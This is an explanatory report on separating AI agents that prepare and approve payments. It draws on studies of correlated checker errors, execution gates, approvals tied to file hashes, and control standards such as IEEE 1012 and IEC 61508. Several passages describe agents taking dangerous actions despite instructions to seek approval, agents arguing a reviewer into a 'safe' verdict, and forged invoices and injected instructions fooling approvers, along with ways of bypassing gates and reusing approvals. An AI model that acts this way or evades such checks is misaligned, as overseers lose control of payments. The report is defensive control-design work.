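| Checks that must all approve | Same 10% chance for every bad payment | Ten payments in a shared blind spot |
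|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 10 |

If further checks have the same blind spot, at least ten bad payments will remain no matter how many are added. After one check, the results look the same whether the checks share a blind spot or make unrelated errors. A company that assumed unrelated errors would therefore expect a second check to leave two bad payments, when a shared blind spot would leave ten or eleven.

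The company can detect the difference by having the approver check the same known bad payments twice, in separate sessions. In the second case in the table, about 5.3% of the bad payments pass both checks, so ρ is (0.053 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.47. Han recommends using the initiator's own mistakes for this test, because an approver may catch errors from other sources more easily.

Estimating the ceiling itself takes many more repetitions. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error could hardly distinguish errors that always passed from errors that passed 97% of the time, but fifty verdicts could.

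More checks can also make the accepted results worse if the checker sometimes rejects correct work. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers were initially correct. After five checks, 79% of the answers that had passed were correct, but after 20 checks the share had fallen to 62%, because few correct answers passed every check while some wrong ones nearly always did. If the checks were on payments, suppliers would probably complain about refusals long before the company reached 20 checks.

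Han tested the theory only on simulated data, and it assumes that the checks are interchangeable, as when one model runs several times. A different model could have a different blind spot. In the example, the second approver might also miss 20 bad payments, including ten in its blind spot. If only four of those ten are also in the first approver's blind spot, about five bad payments get past both. Further checks by the same two models could reduce that to four. The overlap can't be worked out from the models' names, so the company would have to measure it on its own payments.

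### Is context isolation enough?

Some designers of accounting agents argue that context isolation makes segregation of duties work. In their designs, the reviewing agent reads the original invoice and never sees the first agent's reasoning. The agents exchange only fixed fields such as an account code and an amount.

Some evidence supports isolating contexts. Han cites research in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. In a small pilot that Song describes, later reviewers who could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them. Sion and April's results also support isolation. A fresh session also takes few resources, and it did not do significantly worse than self-review in either 2026 experiment.

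But Song's main comparison found almost no benefit, and even Sion and April don't regard context isolation as sufficient. They adapt three kinds of independence from a standard for verifying critical software:

- Technical independence means that the verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or output, and may use a different model.
- Managerial independence means that the builder's orchestration loop doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier.
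- Incentive independence means that the verifier's goal doesn't depend on the builder's success.

If the orchestrator starts A in a fresh session and writes A's instructions, A has some technical independence but no managerial independence. If the orchestrator's goal is to complete the payment, it could also instruct A to help get the payment through, which would remove A's incentive independence.

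Context isolation helps with one part of the forged-invoice fraud. If agent I repeats the email's claim that somebody has already confirmed the new account, an isolated agent A won't see it in I's report. But the account number on the payment will still match the altered supplier register, and A will find the same number on the original invoice because the forger put it there. Using a different model wouldn't change that either, which fits the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, where a separate data source had the larger effect.

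### Honest mistakes and forged inputs

All of these measurements concern honest errors. Song, Sion and April, and Zietsman planted mistakes in otherwise ordinary work, Knight and Leveson used random radar data, and Kim and colleagues and Kohli used standard test questions. None of them tested an attacker who chose inputs to deceive the checker, so the 95.4% detection rate for faulty programs isn't a detection rate for fraud.

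The difference matters because an approver misses only some honest mistakes, while a forger can deliberately send the kind it misses. Suppose a forger sends invoices in several styles and learns that A always accepts one of them. The next 50 forged invoices can all use that style, and in Han's terms α is then 1 for all 50. If the company uses a public model, the forger can also test invoices on it before sending any.

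A second model from another company could make it harder to get a forged invoice approved, because both models would have to accept it. It would help less if both models read and followed the same hidden instruction, as an agent and its verifier did in one of the runs Mao and colleagues described.

To estimate how many forged payments would get through, the company would need to test its approvers with forged invoices and let the testers see which invoices passed before they wrote the next batch.

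## An execution gate outside the agents

Testing an approver with forged invoices shows how often its judgement fails, but even a perfect approver can't stop a payment that the company's software can make without its approval. An orchestrator that collects agent A's answer and then releases the payment itself can lose, misread or ignore a refusal. An execution gate is meant to prevent this. It is a component outside the agents that decides whether a proposed action may run, and the action can't run without its permission.

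Jing built such a gate for agents that run commands and change files on a computer. The agent acts as the planner and drafts actions, a policy gate decides which to approve, an executor carries those out, and an auditor regularly reviews the log. Jing compares this to the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted decisions, another reviewed them and a third carried them out.

The gate applies written rules and uses no language model. The agent can't write to the gate, its policy file or the log. Jing assumes the agent itself may be the adversary, perhaps because it has followed an injected instruction, so rules or records it could edit would offer little protection.

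### One payment from request to execution

Jing's tests used files and commands, but the same sequence would work for payment 311 if agent I saved the payment as a file for the bank:

1. Agent I submits a structured request, which contains an operation from a fixed list, the file's full path and arguments of set types. The gate doesn't have to interpret a free-form command, which an agent could write in many equivalent ways.
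2. The gate compares the request with its policy and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means that a person must approve, and the gate treats silence as a refusal.
3. The gate issues an approval tied to a hash of the file. As with Bybit's transactions, changing any character of the file changes the hash.
4. Just before execution, the executor computes the hash again, compares it with the approved one and checks that the approval is unused.
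5. The executor records the approval as used and submits the file.
6. The auditor later reports any requests that remain unresolved.

The company could have agent A answer in step 2 instead of a person. The orchestrator could still start both agents and carry messages between them, but it couldn't pay anyone without an approval. This restriction holds only if the executor alone can reach the bank and A's answer goes straight to the gate. A broker limits which kinds of action an agent may take, whereas this approval covers one file and can be used only once. A fact stored elsewhere could still change after step 4 unless the payment system repeats the check inside the write transaction.

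### Results from 313 cases

Jing's benchmark has 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations and 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate by expressing it differently. Another 31 cases alter an approved action or misuse an approval, and 32 introduce faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight arrangements with progressively more protection, including these five:

| Arrangement | Bypass attempts that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused |
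|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| The full four-role design | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with the executor rechecking the file's hash | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The bypass figures cover the 117 attempts that could run. A sandbox, which restricts where a program can write whether or not the gate let it run, stopped 27 of the 36 attempts that had passed the gate. Jing warns against crediting that improvement to the four-role design.

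The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran commands on the real system, five of the 66 (7.6%) that tested the sandbox took effect. The simulation had predicted that different commands would succeed, so the agreement between the two totals is partly luck. A direct comparison is stronger evidence that the sandbox matters. Of the 88 commands that Jing ran both with and without it, 45 were stopped only when it was on.

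The sandbox also caused the refusals. It blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks after the gate had approved them, because the gate allowed agents to write in the workspace and a temporary area, while the sandbox allowed them to write only in the working directory. A payment company would have the same problem if its gate approved amounts above the bank's limit for the account.

For payments, the nearest equivalent of the sandbox is a bank that accepts instructions only from the executor. If the orchestrator also holds the bank credentials, it can bypass the gate. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, measured the effect of connecting the gate to the executor on a Linux system. Of 65 test commands, 25 caused forbidden changes when the executor didn't consult the gate. When it did, none caused forbidden changes, and no harmless command was blocked.

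### Models told to seek approval

Telling agents to seek approval would save a company this work, but models that Jing gave that instruction still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations overall. Jing had Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each decide 150 cases five times. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases.

However, the 78.1% includes answers in which the model asked for confirmation. Jing counted these as permission, assuming that the agent would then approve its own request. The Linux study separates asking for confirmation from going ahead at once. Jing found that the models usually did not refuse in 82% to 98% of the cases that the gate would deny, but usually went ahead at once in only 4% to 53% of them.

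The outcome therefore depends heavily on who answers the request for confirmation. An orchestrator written to keep work moving might answer "yes" itself, and then the higher figures apply. If the request goes to an approver outside the orchestrator's control, many of the same operations would wait for a separate decision.

### Two defects in the approvals

Jing's first implementation checked the agent's declared intent, roughly "submit the file for payment 311", but not the file's contents. An agent could get approval, replace the contents and have the executor run the new version. In a test, two of seven variations on this method deleted a decoy file. After Jing tied the approval to the file's exact bytes, none of the seven ran. Across the benchmark's 31 cases of altered actions and misused approvals, adding the executor's hash check raised the number blocked from 19 to 28.

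A file can also change without an attack. If agent I corrects the amount after A has approved the payment, the hash no longer matches and A has to review the payment again. This is inconvenient when the correction is trivial, but the executor can't distinguish trivial corrections from important ones.

The other defect was that approvals could be reused. One version blocked only 77.8% of reuse attempts, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The hash can't detect reuse, because a payment file sent twice is identical both times. Jing has the executor record each use, so that a failure in a later reporting step can't leave the approval available for reuse.

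The benchmark exposed both defects, which design review had missed. The reusable approval had looked like a success in the totals because the recorded decision was normal. A company that buys or builds a gate should submit an altered file and a used approval in a test system, since reading the policy would not reveal either problem.

The log also lost records when several programs wrote to it at once, 9.66% of them with two programs and 31.32% with eight. A lock that made the programs take turns reduced the loss to zero. Agents I and A could lose records in the same way if they write to one log, and losing the record that an approval was used could make that approval valid again.

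### Approvals that the orchestrator can't produce

An approval tied to exact bytes shows what someone approved, but the company also needs to know who could have issued it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a test with two conditions. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. European payment rules already contain the second condition. The code a customer uses to authenticate a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

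For agents I and A, the company should apply the first condition to the orchestrator too. If the orchestrator holds A's credential or can answer on A's channel, it can produce A's approval. The hash then proves only that the orchestrator approved this exact payment.

In September, Microsoft adopted a protocol that ties approvals to specific actions, according to the references in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026). Such protection is not yet standard. Kodathala and colleagues could check eight systems for running agents on this point, and four allowed the action to change after approval.

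Fifteen current language models, tested as approvers, caught 30% of the harmful actions when they read the agent's own description, and 98% when trusted software wrote the description from the action itself. With the software's descriptions, they also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled the harmful ones, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material.

A gate can provide this kind of description because it already has the exact payment. The description would protect A from an orchestrator that changes the account number in its summary, as the altered website misled Bybit's signers. It wouldn't expose the forged invoice, because the gate would correctly show the invoice's account number, which matches the altered register.

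A gate outside the agents can still be part of the orchestrator. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that checks agents' tool calls and messages against policies the agents can't change. Omega's orchestrator enforces those policies, and it also starts and schedules the agents. This suits Omega's purpose of protecting agents from a hostile cloud operator, and its designers count the orchestrator among the parts that users must trust. But it doesn't help a company that is worried about the orchestrator itself.

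### Who may grant authority in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for running agents written in Lean, a programming language in which developers can also prove properties of their code. Agents form a tree in which a parent can start children and give each one a grant, a list of what the child may do. The team proved that no agent can issue itself a grant and that a new child's grant never exceeds its parent's. An agent can't write to where its grant is stored, so injected text may change what the agent attempts but not what it is allowed to do.

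L3M divides software builds among a writer, a gate and an executor. The writer can edit a file but not run it, the gate approves the file's exact bytes by their hash, and the executor runs only the approved bytes. In the simplest case, an agent edits a build script and a person approves it. The approval also covers the files the script includes and the other scripts it calls. Any later edit cancels the approval.

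However, the agent can reuse the approval until somebody edits the script. That is sensible for a build script, which developers run many times a day, but a payment also needs Jing's single-use rule.

The rule against self-granting doesn't by itself separate I from A. As in the earlier delegation graph, an orchestrator that is the parent of both must hold both "prepare" and "approve". It could therefore start another child with different instructions and the right to approve. L3M also allows a parent's handover of a file to serve as the gate, which would make the orchestrator the approver. To separate I from A, a person would again have to issue A's grant directly and leave "approve" out of the orchestrator's grant.

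Messages follow the tree too. By default, siblings can't write to each other, but each can exchange messages with their parent. Agent I therefore can't send its claim that somebody has verified the account directly to agent A, but the orchestrator can pass it on.

L3M can also have a second model, which has no tools, review risky actions. Eisenach and colleagues call this an additional defence, "not a boundary". In their tests on 37 computing tasks, the reviewer's first verdict was "safe" about two thirds of the time. Otherwise, the proposing agent could defend its action, and about nine in ten second rounds ended with "safe". Some of those defences were presumably sound, but the reviewer received the reasons only from the agent it was reviewing, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that such reasons may omit where a value came from. A payment company would run the same risk if it let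 agent I dispute refusals with agent A.

With a command line and no review, L3M's agents solved 41.7% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 27.0% when they were limited to actions that the system could undo or had restricted in advance. Reviewing the command-line actions left the success rate about the same but required roughly 85% more model calls. The team had not yet tuned the system, so both the drop in success rate and the number of extra calls may shrink.

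### Agents that can't message each other

In the design that Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes, agents have no way to send one another messages. Each agent has a role and sees only the part of the system's data that the role requires, called its slice. Sterling writes an agent as a function, which for A would be

a = α(s, ω)

where s is A's slice, ω is the sequence of outside responses A receives, including its language model's answers, and a is the action it proposes. Nothing else enters the function. If I's report isn't in A's slice, changing the report can't change A's proposal.

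Agents only propose changes. A central component, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, works out what the data would look like after each change and checks it against a fixed list of conditions. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes spending $45,000 and the other $60,000. The budget covers either purchase but not both. The meta-agent handles one proposal at a time, so it accepts the first and refuses the second. Each decision adds exactly one entry to a permanent log.

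For payments, one condition could be that no payment is released until A's role has marked it as approved. Sterling proved that agents can't put the system in a state that breaks such a condition, even with deliberately harmful proposals. Like an orchestrator, the meta-agent sees all the data and controls every change, but it can't skip the condition to complete a payment. A human supervisor can override it.

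This means agent A doesn't depend on what agent I tells it, but agent I can still influence A by changing data that A reads. Sterling notes that once one agent's change is accepted, any other agent whose slice includes the same data can see it. If agent I is allowed to propose changes to bank details and no condition forbids the forged one, the meta-agent accepts it and agent A reads the new account number in the register. Another condition could require the treasury team's record of a phone call for every new account.

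The proof also doesn't cover the software that runs the agents. That software assembles the text for A's language model. If a developer added I's report to that text, perhaps as background, this would reopen the channel the design removed.

### Valid approvals of bad payments

Some gates check where the details of an action came from. *AgentCap* (2026) ties each token to one approved action and a limited number of calls, and it can reject a payment whose recipient appears only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent read. This would stop the forged payment as long as the account number appeared only in the email. Once I has copied the number into the register, the gate would stop the payment only if it treated the register as untrusted. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) sets a separate requirement for each field, so permission to use the invoice's amount doesn't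 extend to its account number.

A single-use approval also doesn't stop an orchestrator from resubmitting payment 311 until A approves it. Kodathala and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests, merging duplicates and locking out a requester after repeated refusals. They could test this in seven systems, none of which limited the number of requests within a run. For payments, the gate could send any further request to pay a refused invoice to a person.

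Jing leaves collusion between agents out of scope, and the benchmark has no case in which a second agent wrongly approves what the first proposes. If A gave such an approval, the gate would confirm that it was genuine, unused and tied to the right file, and the executor would then send the money to the forger. The same would happen without collusion if A had merely trusted the altered register.

In the earlier arithmetic, A approved 74 of the 200 bad payments and refused 126. Suppose a fault in the orchestrator releases 20 of the refused payments, so 94 bad payments leave the company. A working gate would stop those 20, but the other 74 would still go out because each has a valid approval.

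## What the cases share and how to rebuild the payment approval

A gate can't stop a bad payment that A has approved, so the company also has to make A's approval more reliable. In each case so far, two roles had separate identities or ran as separate agents but shared something else, and the right fix depended on what they shared.

| Shared component and case | Error or attack | What separate identities prevented | Separation that would have helped | Strength of the evidence |
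|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person behind both accounts: GitHub's Actions bot | Loophole that researchers demonstrated | Approval from the author's own account, but not from the bot's | Comparing the people behind the accounts | Strong: GitHub accepted the report and added a setting |
| Credential: one Entra blueprint | Neither, a feature of the design | A hijacked agent using the other's permissions | A blueprint, owner and runtime for each role | Strong on the design, from Microsoft's documentation, but no incident |
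| Instruction channel: ServiceNow's agent teams | Demonstrated attack | Nothing, since both agents ran as the administrator | Separate teams | Fair: one researcher's tests of behaviour that ServiceNow called intended |
| Prompt wording: the pilot by Zheng and colleagues | Error | Nothing | Separately written instructions | Weak: no count of the wrong refusals |
| Test software: Sion and April | Error | Nothing | None, because the software itself needed a test | Strong: the researchers rescored the same tests after a repair |
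| Memory: the proof-search system | Error | Nothing | A library without the reviewers' comments | Fair: the researchers measured exposure but not harm |
| Display: Bybit's signing website | Attack | Theft with only one or two stolen keys | A second device that recomputes the transaction | Strong: a real theft that two companies traced to the same cause |
| Data source: the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues | Simulated errors | Not tested | A source with separate upstream data | Strong within the benchmark, which used small models |
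| Model: Song, and Sion and April | Planted errors | Not tested | Unclear: a fresh session in one study, an added model in the other | Mixed |

Separate identities helped when someone would otherwise have needed only one account or key. They did not prevent the errors, because a flawed prompt or a broken test harness can affect two agents without anyone logging in as either.

### Shared control and similar mistakes

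Some of these components let one party decide for both roles, while others only make the two roles' mistakes more alike. Reliability engineers make a similar distinction. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) describes an oil and gas installation where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them drew hydraulic power from one unit, and air had probably stayed in the lines after an overhaul. The report calls the unit a common component, which a reliability calculation should ideally treat as a separate source of failure.

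In the contrasting example, two similar valves in the same pipe both wear out because the pipe carries more sand. The sand is the root cause. The coupling factor is the valves' similarity and shared location, which cause no failure by themselves but let the sand damage both.

The blueprint's credential, the person behind two GitHub accounts and Bybit's signing website resemble the hydraulic unit. Whoever controls one of them can choose which transaction gets through, so a more careful approver adds little protection. A shared model or prompt wording is more like the valves' similarity, because it makes some errors likely to pass both agents, and the company can measure how many do. The supplier register falls between the two. A false entry can determine A's answer for one supplier, but it can't make A approve every payment.

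### Three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012

Engineers have long had to decide when the people who check software are independent of those who write it. IEEE (2005), a professional association of engineers, defined three requirements for this independence in an edition of its standard 1012 that has since been replaced.

- Technical independence means that the verifiers didn't help develop the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own tools where possible, and test any shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software.
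- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when. It reports its findings to the developers and to the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that the developers don't control the verifiers' budget, so they can't divert the money when a project runs late.

The National Academies, which advise the US government, call independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of this kind of verification. They warn that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to reduce verification when they should increase it.

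IEEE ranks five arrangements from fully to minimally independent. In one, a main contractor manages both development and verification. The verifiers keep their own staff and budget but report to the contractor, so IEEE rates their managerial independence as only conditional. An orchestrator that runs both I and A is in a position like the contractor's. IEEE considers the contractor arrangement suitable for important systems, but says that regulations and standards generally require full independence where a failure could cause significant financial loss.

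Sion and April's version for agents bars the builder's orchestration loop from running the verifier and replaces financial independence with incentive independence. Requiring financial independence is still useful, though, because an orchestrator that sets the limit on how much text A may process can end a review before A reaches the question about the bank account.

Sion and April also say that a verifier should report defects but never repair them, since one that does becomes a second builder. If A corrected an account number and then approved the payment, nobody would have reviewed A's correction.

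### How IEC 61508 scores shared failures

IEEE's requirements don't estimate how often two safeguards will fail together. The International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard, IEC 61508, includes a method for doing so when a system has redundant channels, such as two controllers that can each shut down a plant. The result is a value for β, the beta factor used earlier for payments. A draft from IEC (1997) sets out the method:

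1. An engineer answers a checklist of possible defences. Each "yes" adds points to a score X, for defences that automatic self-tests make more effective, or Y, for those they don't, and often to both.
2. The engineer looks up a third score, Z, which is higher if the self-tests run often and detect most faults.
3. For faults that the self-tests can't detect, the total is S = X + Y. For faults they can detect, it is X(Z + 1) + Y.
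4. A table converts each total into β. For controllers, β is 5% below 45 points, 2% from 45 to 70, 1% from 70 to 120, and 0.5% above that.

In one IEC example, two controllers use different technologies and have good self-tests, with X = 33.5, Y = 25.5 and Z = 2. For undetectable faults, the total is 59 and β is 2%. For detectable faults, the total is 33.5 × 3 + 25.5 = 126, so β falls to 0.5%. With poor self-tests, Z is zero and β is 2% for both kinds of fault.

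The points reflect how effective the committee considered each measure. Using controllers built by different designers who didn't communicate earns 2 points, and using different electrical technologies earns 7. Blocking all information between the channels, except what testing and voting require, earns only 1. Testing the system against every relevant environmental influence, such as heat, vibration and electrical interference, earns 20. By this standard, a company that gives I and A different developers but never tests them under a shared fault would have its priorities backwards.

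The method can't produce a β for I and A. IEC restricted it to hardware, saying that modelling software failures wasn't practicable. It based the points on engineering judgement because it knew of no suitable data. The annex in the IEC (2010) edition also covers only hardware-related failures. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, object that the standard doesn't explain how IEC assigned points to its 37 questions. They propose 33 more questions, mostly about programmable controllers and the people who design, run and maintain the system.

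Field data suggest that engineers' estimates of β can be much too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and recommended values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. If A misses 10% of bad payments that have no shared cause, 29 of the 200 bad payments get through when β is 5%, and 47 get through when it is 15%. Figures for valves and gas detectors don't carry over to AI agents, but they are a good reason to measure β instead of guessing it.

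### What audit guidance says about agents in conflicting roles

COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for companies' internal controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies that framework to AI, including agents that coordinate tasks. One of the main risks it lists for such agents is routing rules that violate segregation of duties. Companies should simulate routing changes before using them and have several people approve each one.

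In one of COSO's examples, an AI workflow assigned reviewers to audit documents and sent some to a junior employee because of a wrong "expertise" label. The workflow's owner added a second check for high-risk documents. The same problem would arise if an orchestrator could choose which approver reviews a payment.

COSO also recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. Under this rule, an employee who edits A's prompt shouldn't also approve payments. But COSO doesn't discuss two agents with separate accounts under one orchestrator, and a company could apply the rule to all its employees and still let the orchestrator instruct A. COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of independent models. It doesn't specify in its description of this method that the models should read different data, although a new data source helped more than a new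 model in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues.

COSO's advice on evidence is more directly useful. If managers rely on an AI system's output as evidence that a financial reporting control works, COSO says the company should document the prompt, configuration and model version and keep enough evidence to support the control. An auditor could then at least see whether the same team wrote the instructions for I and A. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes such supporting guidance from COSO's authoritative frameworks.

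Guidance for auditors is less specific. According to CalCPA, a Californian accountants' association, recent changes to the PCAOB's audit standards address technology-assisted analysis in general, not AI specifically. CAQ (2025), a US body that represents audit firms, reported that speakers at a December conference reminded auditors to document how a model is designed and to maintain human oversight of AI-driven controls. A person who approves whatever A recommends without checking it might still count as human oversight.

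*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), by two PwC consultants, describes the orchestrator problem most clearly. Its example is an unnamed technology company, possibly a composite, whose agents worked in four separate business systems. When one agent closed a sale, others recorded the revenue, bought outside services to fulfil the contract and raised the salesperson's commission. No agent had conflicting permissions, and every access review passed. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 sales on which the commission exceeded the profit.

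Acciarri and Sullivan place the conflict in the orchestration layer. They recommend that companies include that layer in their financial control assessments and judge segregation of duties across the whole chain of agents. But none of the agents in their story approves another's work. A payment chain always includes both "prepare" and "approve", since the company needs both to pay anyone, so the auditor also has to ask whether one person or program can determine the result of both steps.

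### The approval rebuilt

The company can keep its orchestrator for purchasing. Agent I still reads invoices and prepares payments, but the orchestrator's control ends when I submits a payment. Everything after that belongs to the payment system or the treasury team:

| Part of the approval | Rebuilt arrangement | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| What starts A | The payment system, once for each submitted payment | Two payment-system administrators together |
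| A's account | Its own blueprint, credential and runtime | Two identity administrators together, neither from purchasing |
| A's prompt | Fixed questions, stored where the orchestrator can't write | One treasury employee proposes a change and another approves it |
| What A reads about the payment | The record in the payment system, through A's own connection | Agent I, but only until it submits the payment |
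| What A checks the amount against | The purchase order and the delivery record | The purchasing clerk and the warehouse, but not I |
| What A checks the account against | The receiving bank's answer and the treasury team's record of a phone call | The bank and treasury employees |
| A's memory | Nothing carried over from earlier payments | Nobody |
| A's model | A fixed version that has passed the company's tests | The treasury team, after repeating the tests |
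| What A's approval covers | The hash of one complete payment record, for one use | Nobody, since any change to the record cancels the approval |
| Release of the money | The payment system alone holds the bank credentials | Two payment-system administrators together |

A signs its answer with a key that the orchestrator doesn't have. AWS similarly recommends sorting agents into trust zones by role and risk, with separate signing keys for each zone.

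The evidence doesn't show which model A should use. The treasury team can start with whichever one misses the fewest bad payments in its own tests, even if I uses the same model, and add a second model for large payments if it catches enough of what the first misses. COSO treats a vendor's model update as a significant change that a company should assess before it affects operations. Without that assessment, an update that reaches I and A on the same day could give both a new blind spot.

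With these changes, the forged invoice would go through the process like this:

1. Agent I reads the email, enters the forger's account number in the supplier register and submits payment 311.
2. The payment system locks the payment record against editing, computes its hash and starts A.
3. A asks the receiving bank who holds the account. The forger has opened it in a similar company name, so the bank reports a near match. A's answer to the treasury team's question about the account holder is "cannot tell".
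4. A looks for a record of a phone call confirming this account number. There is none, so A refuses the payment.
5. The payment system holds payment 311 and informs the treasury team and the orchestrator at the same time, as IEEE asks of verifiers. The orchestrator can't start A again.
6. A treasury employee phones the supplier, using the number in the signed contract, and learns that it hasn't changed banks.

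If the supplier had really changed banks, the employee would record the call and ask the payment system for a new review. Once A approved, the payment system would lock the supplier's record, confirm that the payment's hash and the phone record were still valid, mark the approval as used and send the money.

Most of this review compares one field with another. The payment system should enforce those comparisons itself, so that a payment to an unconfirmed account fails even if A approves it. A language model is more useful for questions that need interpretation, such as whether "site works, phase 2" on an invoice is the job the company ordered. A company with no such questions may not need an AI approver.

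The rebuilt process still has shared components. Two payment-system administrators working together could change what starts A and what releases the money. Segregation of duties makes this ordinary kind of collusion harder but can't eliminate it.

### Testing one shared fault at a time

The table of owners describes how the process should work, so the company needs to test whether it works that way. In a copy of the system that can't send real money, a tester submits a bad payment that A normally refuses, introduces one fault in a component that I and A might share, and submits the payment again.

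| Link under test | Fault to introduce | Result that shows independence |
|---|---|---|
| Start and restart | Have the orchestrator request ten more reviews after a refusal | A doesn't run again |
| Credential | Request A's token with the credential that I's software uses | The identity system refuses |
| Prompt | Add "the register is already verified" to the orchestrator's prompt template | A's prompt and answer don't change |
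| Messages | Have I report that somebody confirmed the account by phone | A still refuses |
| Memory | Save the same claim in every store that I can write to | A still refuses |
| Display | Put a harmless payment in the orchestrator's summary | A reviews the real payment and refuses |
| Data source | Put the false account and a false phone number in the supplier register | A still refuses |
| Model | Submit mistakes that I actually made, with no hints | A misses no more of them than of other errors |
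| Approval | Change the payment after a genuine approval, or submit it twice | The payment system rejects it |
| Answer format | Make A's answer unreadable | The payment waits, and somebody gets an alert |

The tester should check the log to see which component stopped the payment. If the payment system blocked it after A had approved it, the money was safe, but A failed the test. As in the earlier tests of A, the batch also needs good payments.

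One attempt is usually enough to test the credential, since the identity system should return the same result every time. A's judgement can vary, so the tests that depend on it need repeating. If A refuses the payment in all 30 runs, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a miss.

The company should repeat the tests whenever somebody changes a model, prompt, connection or permission. It should also check the test harness itself. Sion and April's harness reported hundreds of tests as failures when it had been unable to run them, and a faulty harness here could record A's crashes as refusals.

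### What the separation costs

Suppose that 98 of the company's 9,800 good payments follow a genuine change of bank, and that each phone call takes 15 minutes. The calls take about 25 hours, and some suppliers will wait a day or more for their money. If the receiving bank reports a near match on 2% of the remaining good payments, the treasury team has 194 more to look into, which takes another 16 hours at five minutes each. The total is about 41 hours per 10,000 payments.

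In the earlier arithmetic, the bank check stopped 54 bad payments that had passed because of false register entries. On these invented figures, the company spends about 45 minutes of staff time for each bad payment stopped. That is worthwhile if the typical payment is $20,000, but perhaps not if it is $40. The company could make phone calls only for payments above a set amount, though a forger who learned the limit could stay below it.

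The payment system's final check adds almost no delay, and A still reviews each payment once. Adding a second approver would roughly double the cost of running the models and block more good payments. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of good payments and their errors are unrelated, one approver would block 490 of 9,800 good payments and two would block about 956.

Separate components also take more work to maintain. Hauge and colleagues note that when a plant uses many different kinds of devices, technicians become less familiar with each one, which can lead to mistakes. A company with two models, two runtimes and two sets of credentials may have the same problem, especially if only one employee understands A's configuration.

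### Some sharing is unavoidable

An engineer could fairly object that I and A will always share something. They work for the same company, probably run on the same cloud platform, and may use models trained on much of the same text. Even separate data sources can depend on the same telephone network. No approver, human or AI, would be independent if independence required sharing nothing.

IEEE requires less than that. It lets verifiers share compilers and expensive simulators with developers, provided they test those tools. Commercial tools with a long history of use are exempt from the tests, and for these IEEE says verifying the input data matters most. By the same reasoning, I and A could share a cloud platform or a model, while the company focuses on separating the evidence about the bank account.

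The fault tests help decide what to separate first. If a shared fault affects a fraction p of N bad payments, and A's miss rate is q with the fault and m without it, removing the fault should stop about

N × p × (q − m)

more bad payments. The table uses invented values for four faults among the 200 bad payments, with m = 10%:

| Shared fault | Share of bad payments affected (p) | A's miss rate with the fault (q) | Additional bad payments stopped |
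|---|---|---|---|
| False entry in the supplier register | 30% | 100% | 54 |
| Wrong summary from the orchestrator | 5% | 100% | 9 |
| Blind spot in a shared model | 10% | 40% | 6 |
| Flaw in a shared prompt | 1% | 100% | about 2 |

This company should obtain outside evidence about accounts before paying for a second model. The order might be different for a company whose agents can't edit the register. The tests provide q and m, but p has to come from the company's record of past bad payments, which omits any that nobody discovered.

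Past frequency is also a poor guide to attacks. A forger looks for any shared component the company has left in place, so a fault that has never occurred could account for most of next year's losses. The company should therefore separate A from anything an outsider can influence, such as the mailbox and the parts of the register that I fills in from emails, even if p has been close to zero. It should also replace a shared credential that could release every payment with separate ones before anyone steals it.

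Sharing a component matters much less when its failure leads to a refusal. If the cloud platform that runs I and A goes down, both agents stop, and the payment system treats a missing response from A as a refusal. The outage delays payments to suppliers but doesn't send money to a forger.
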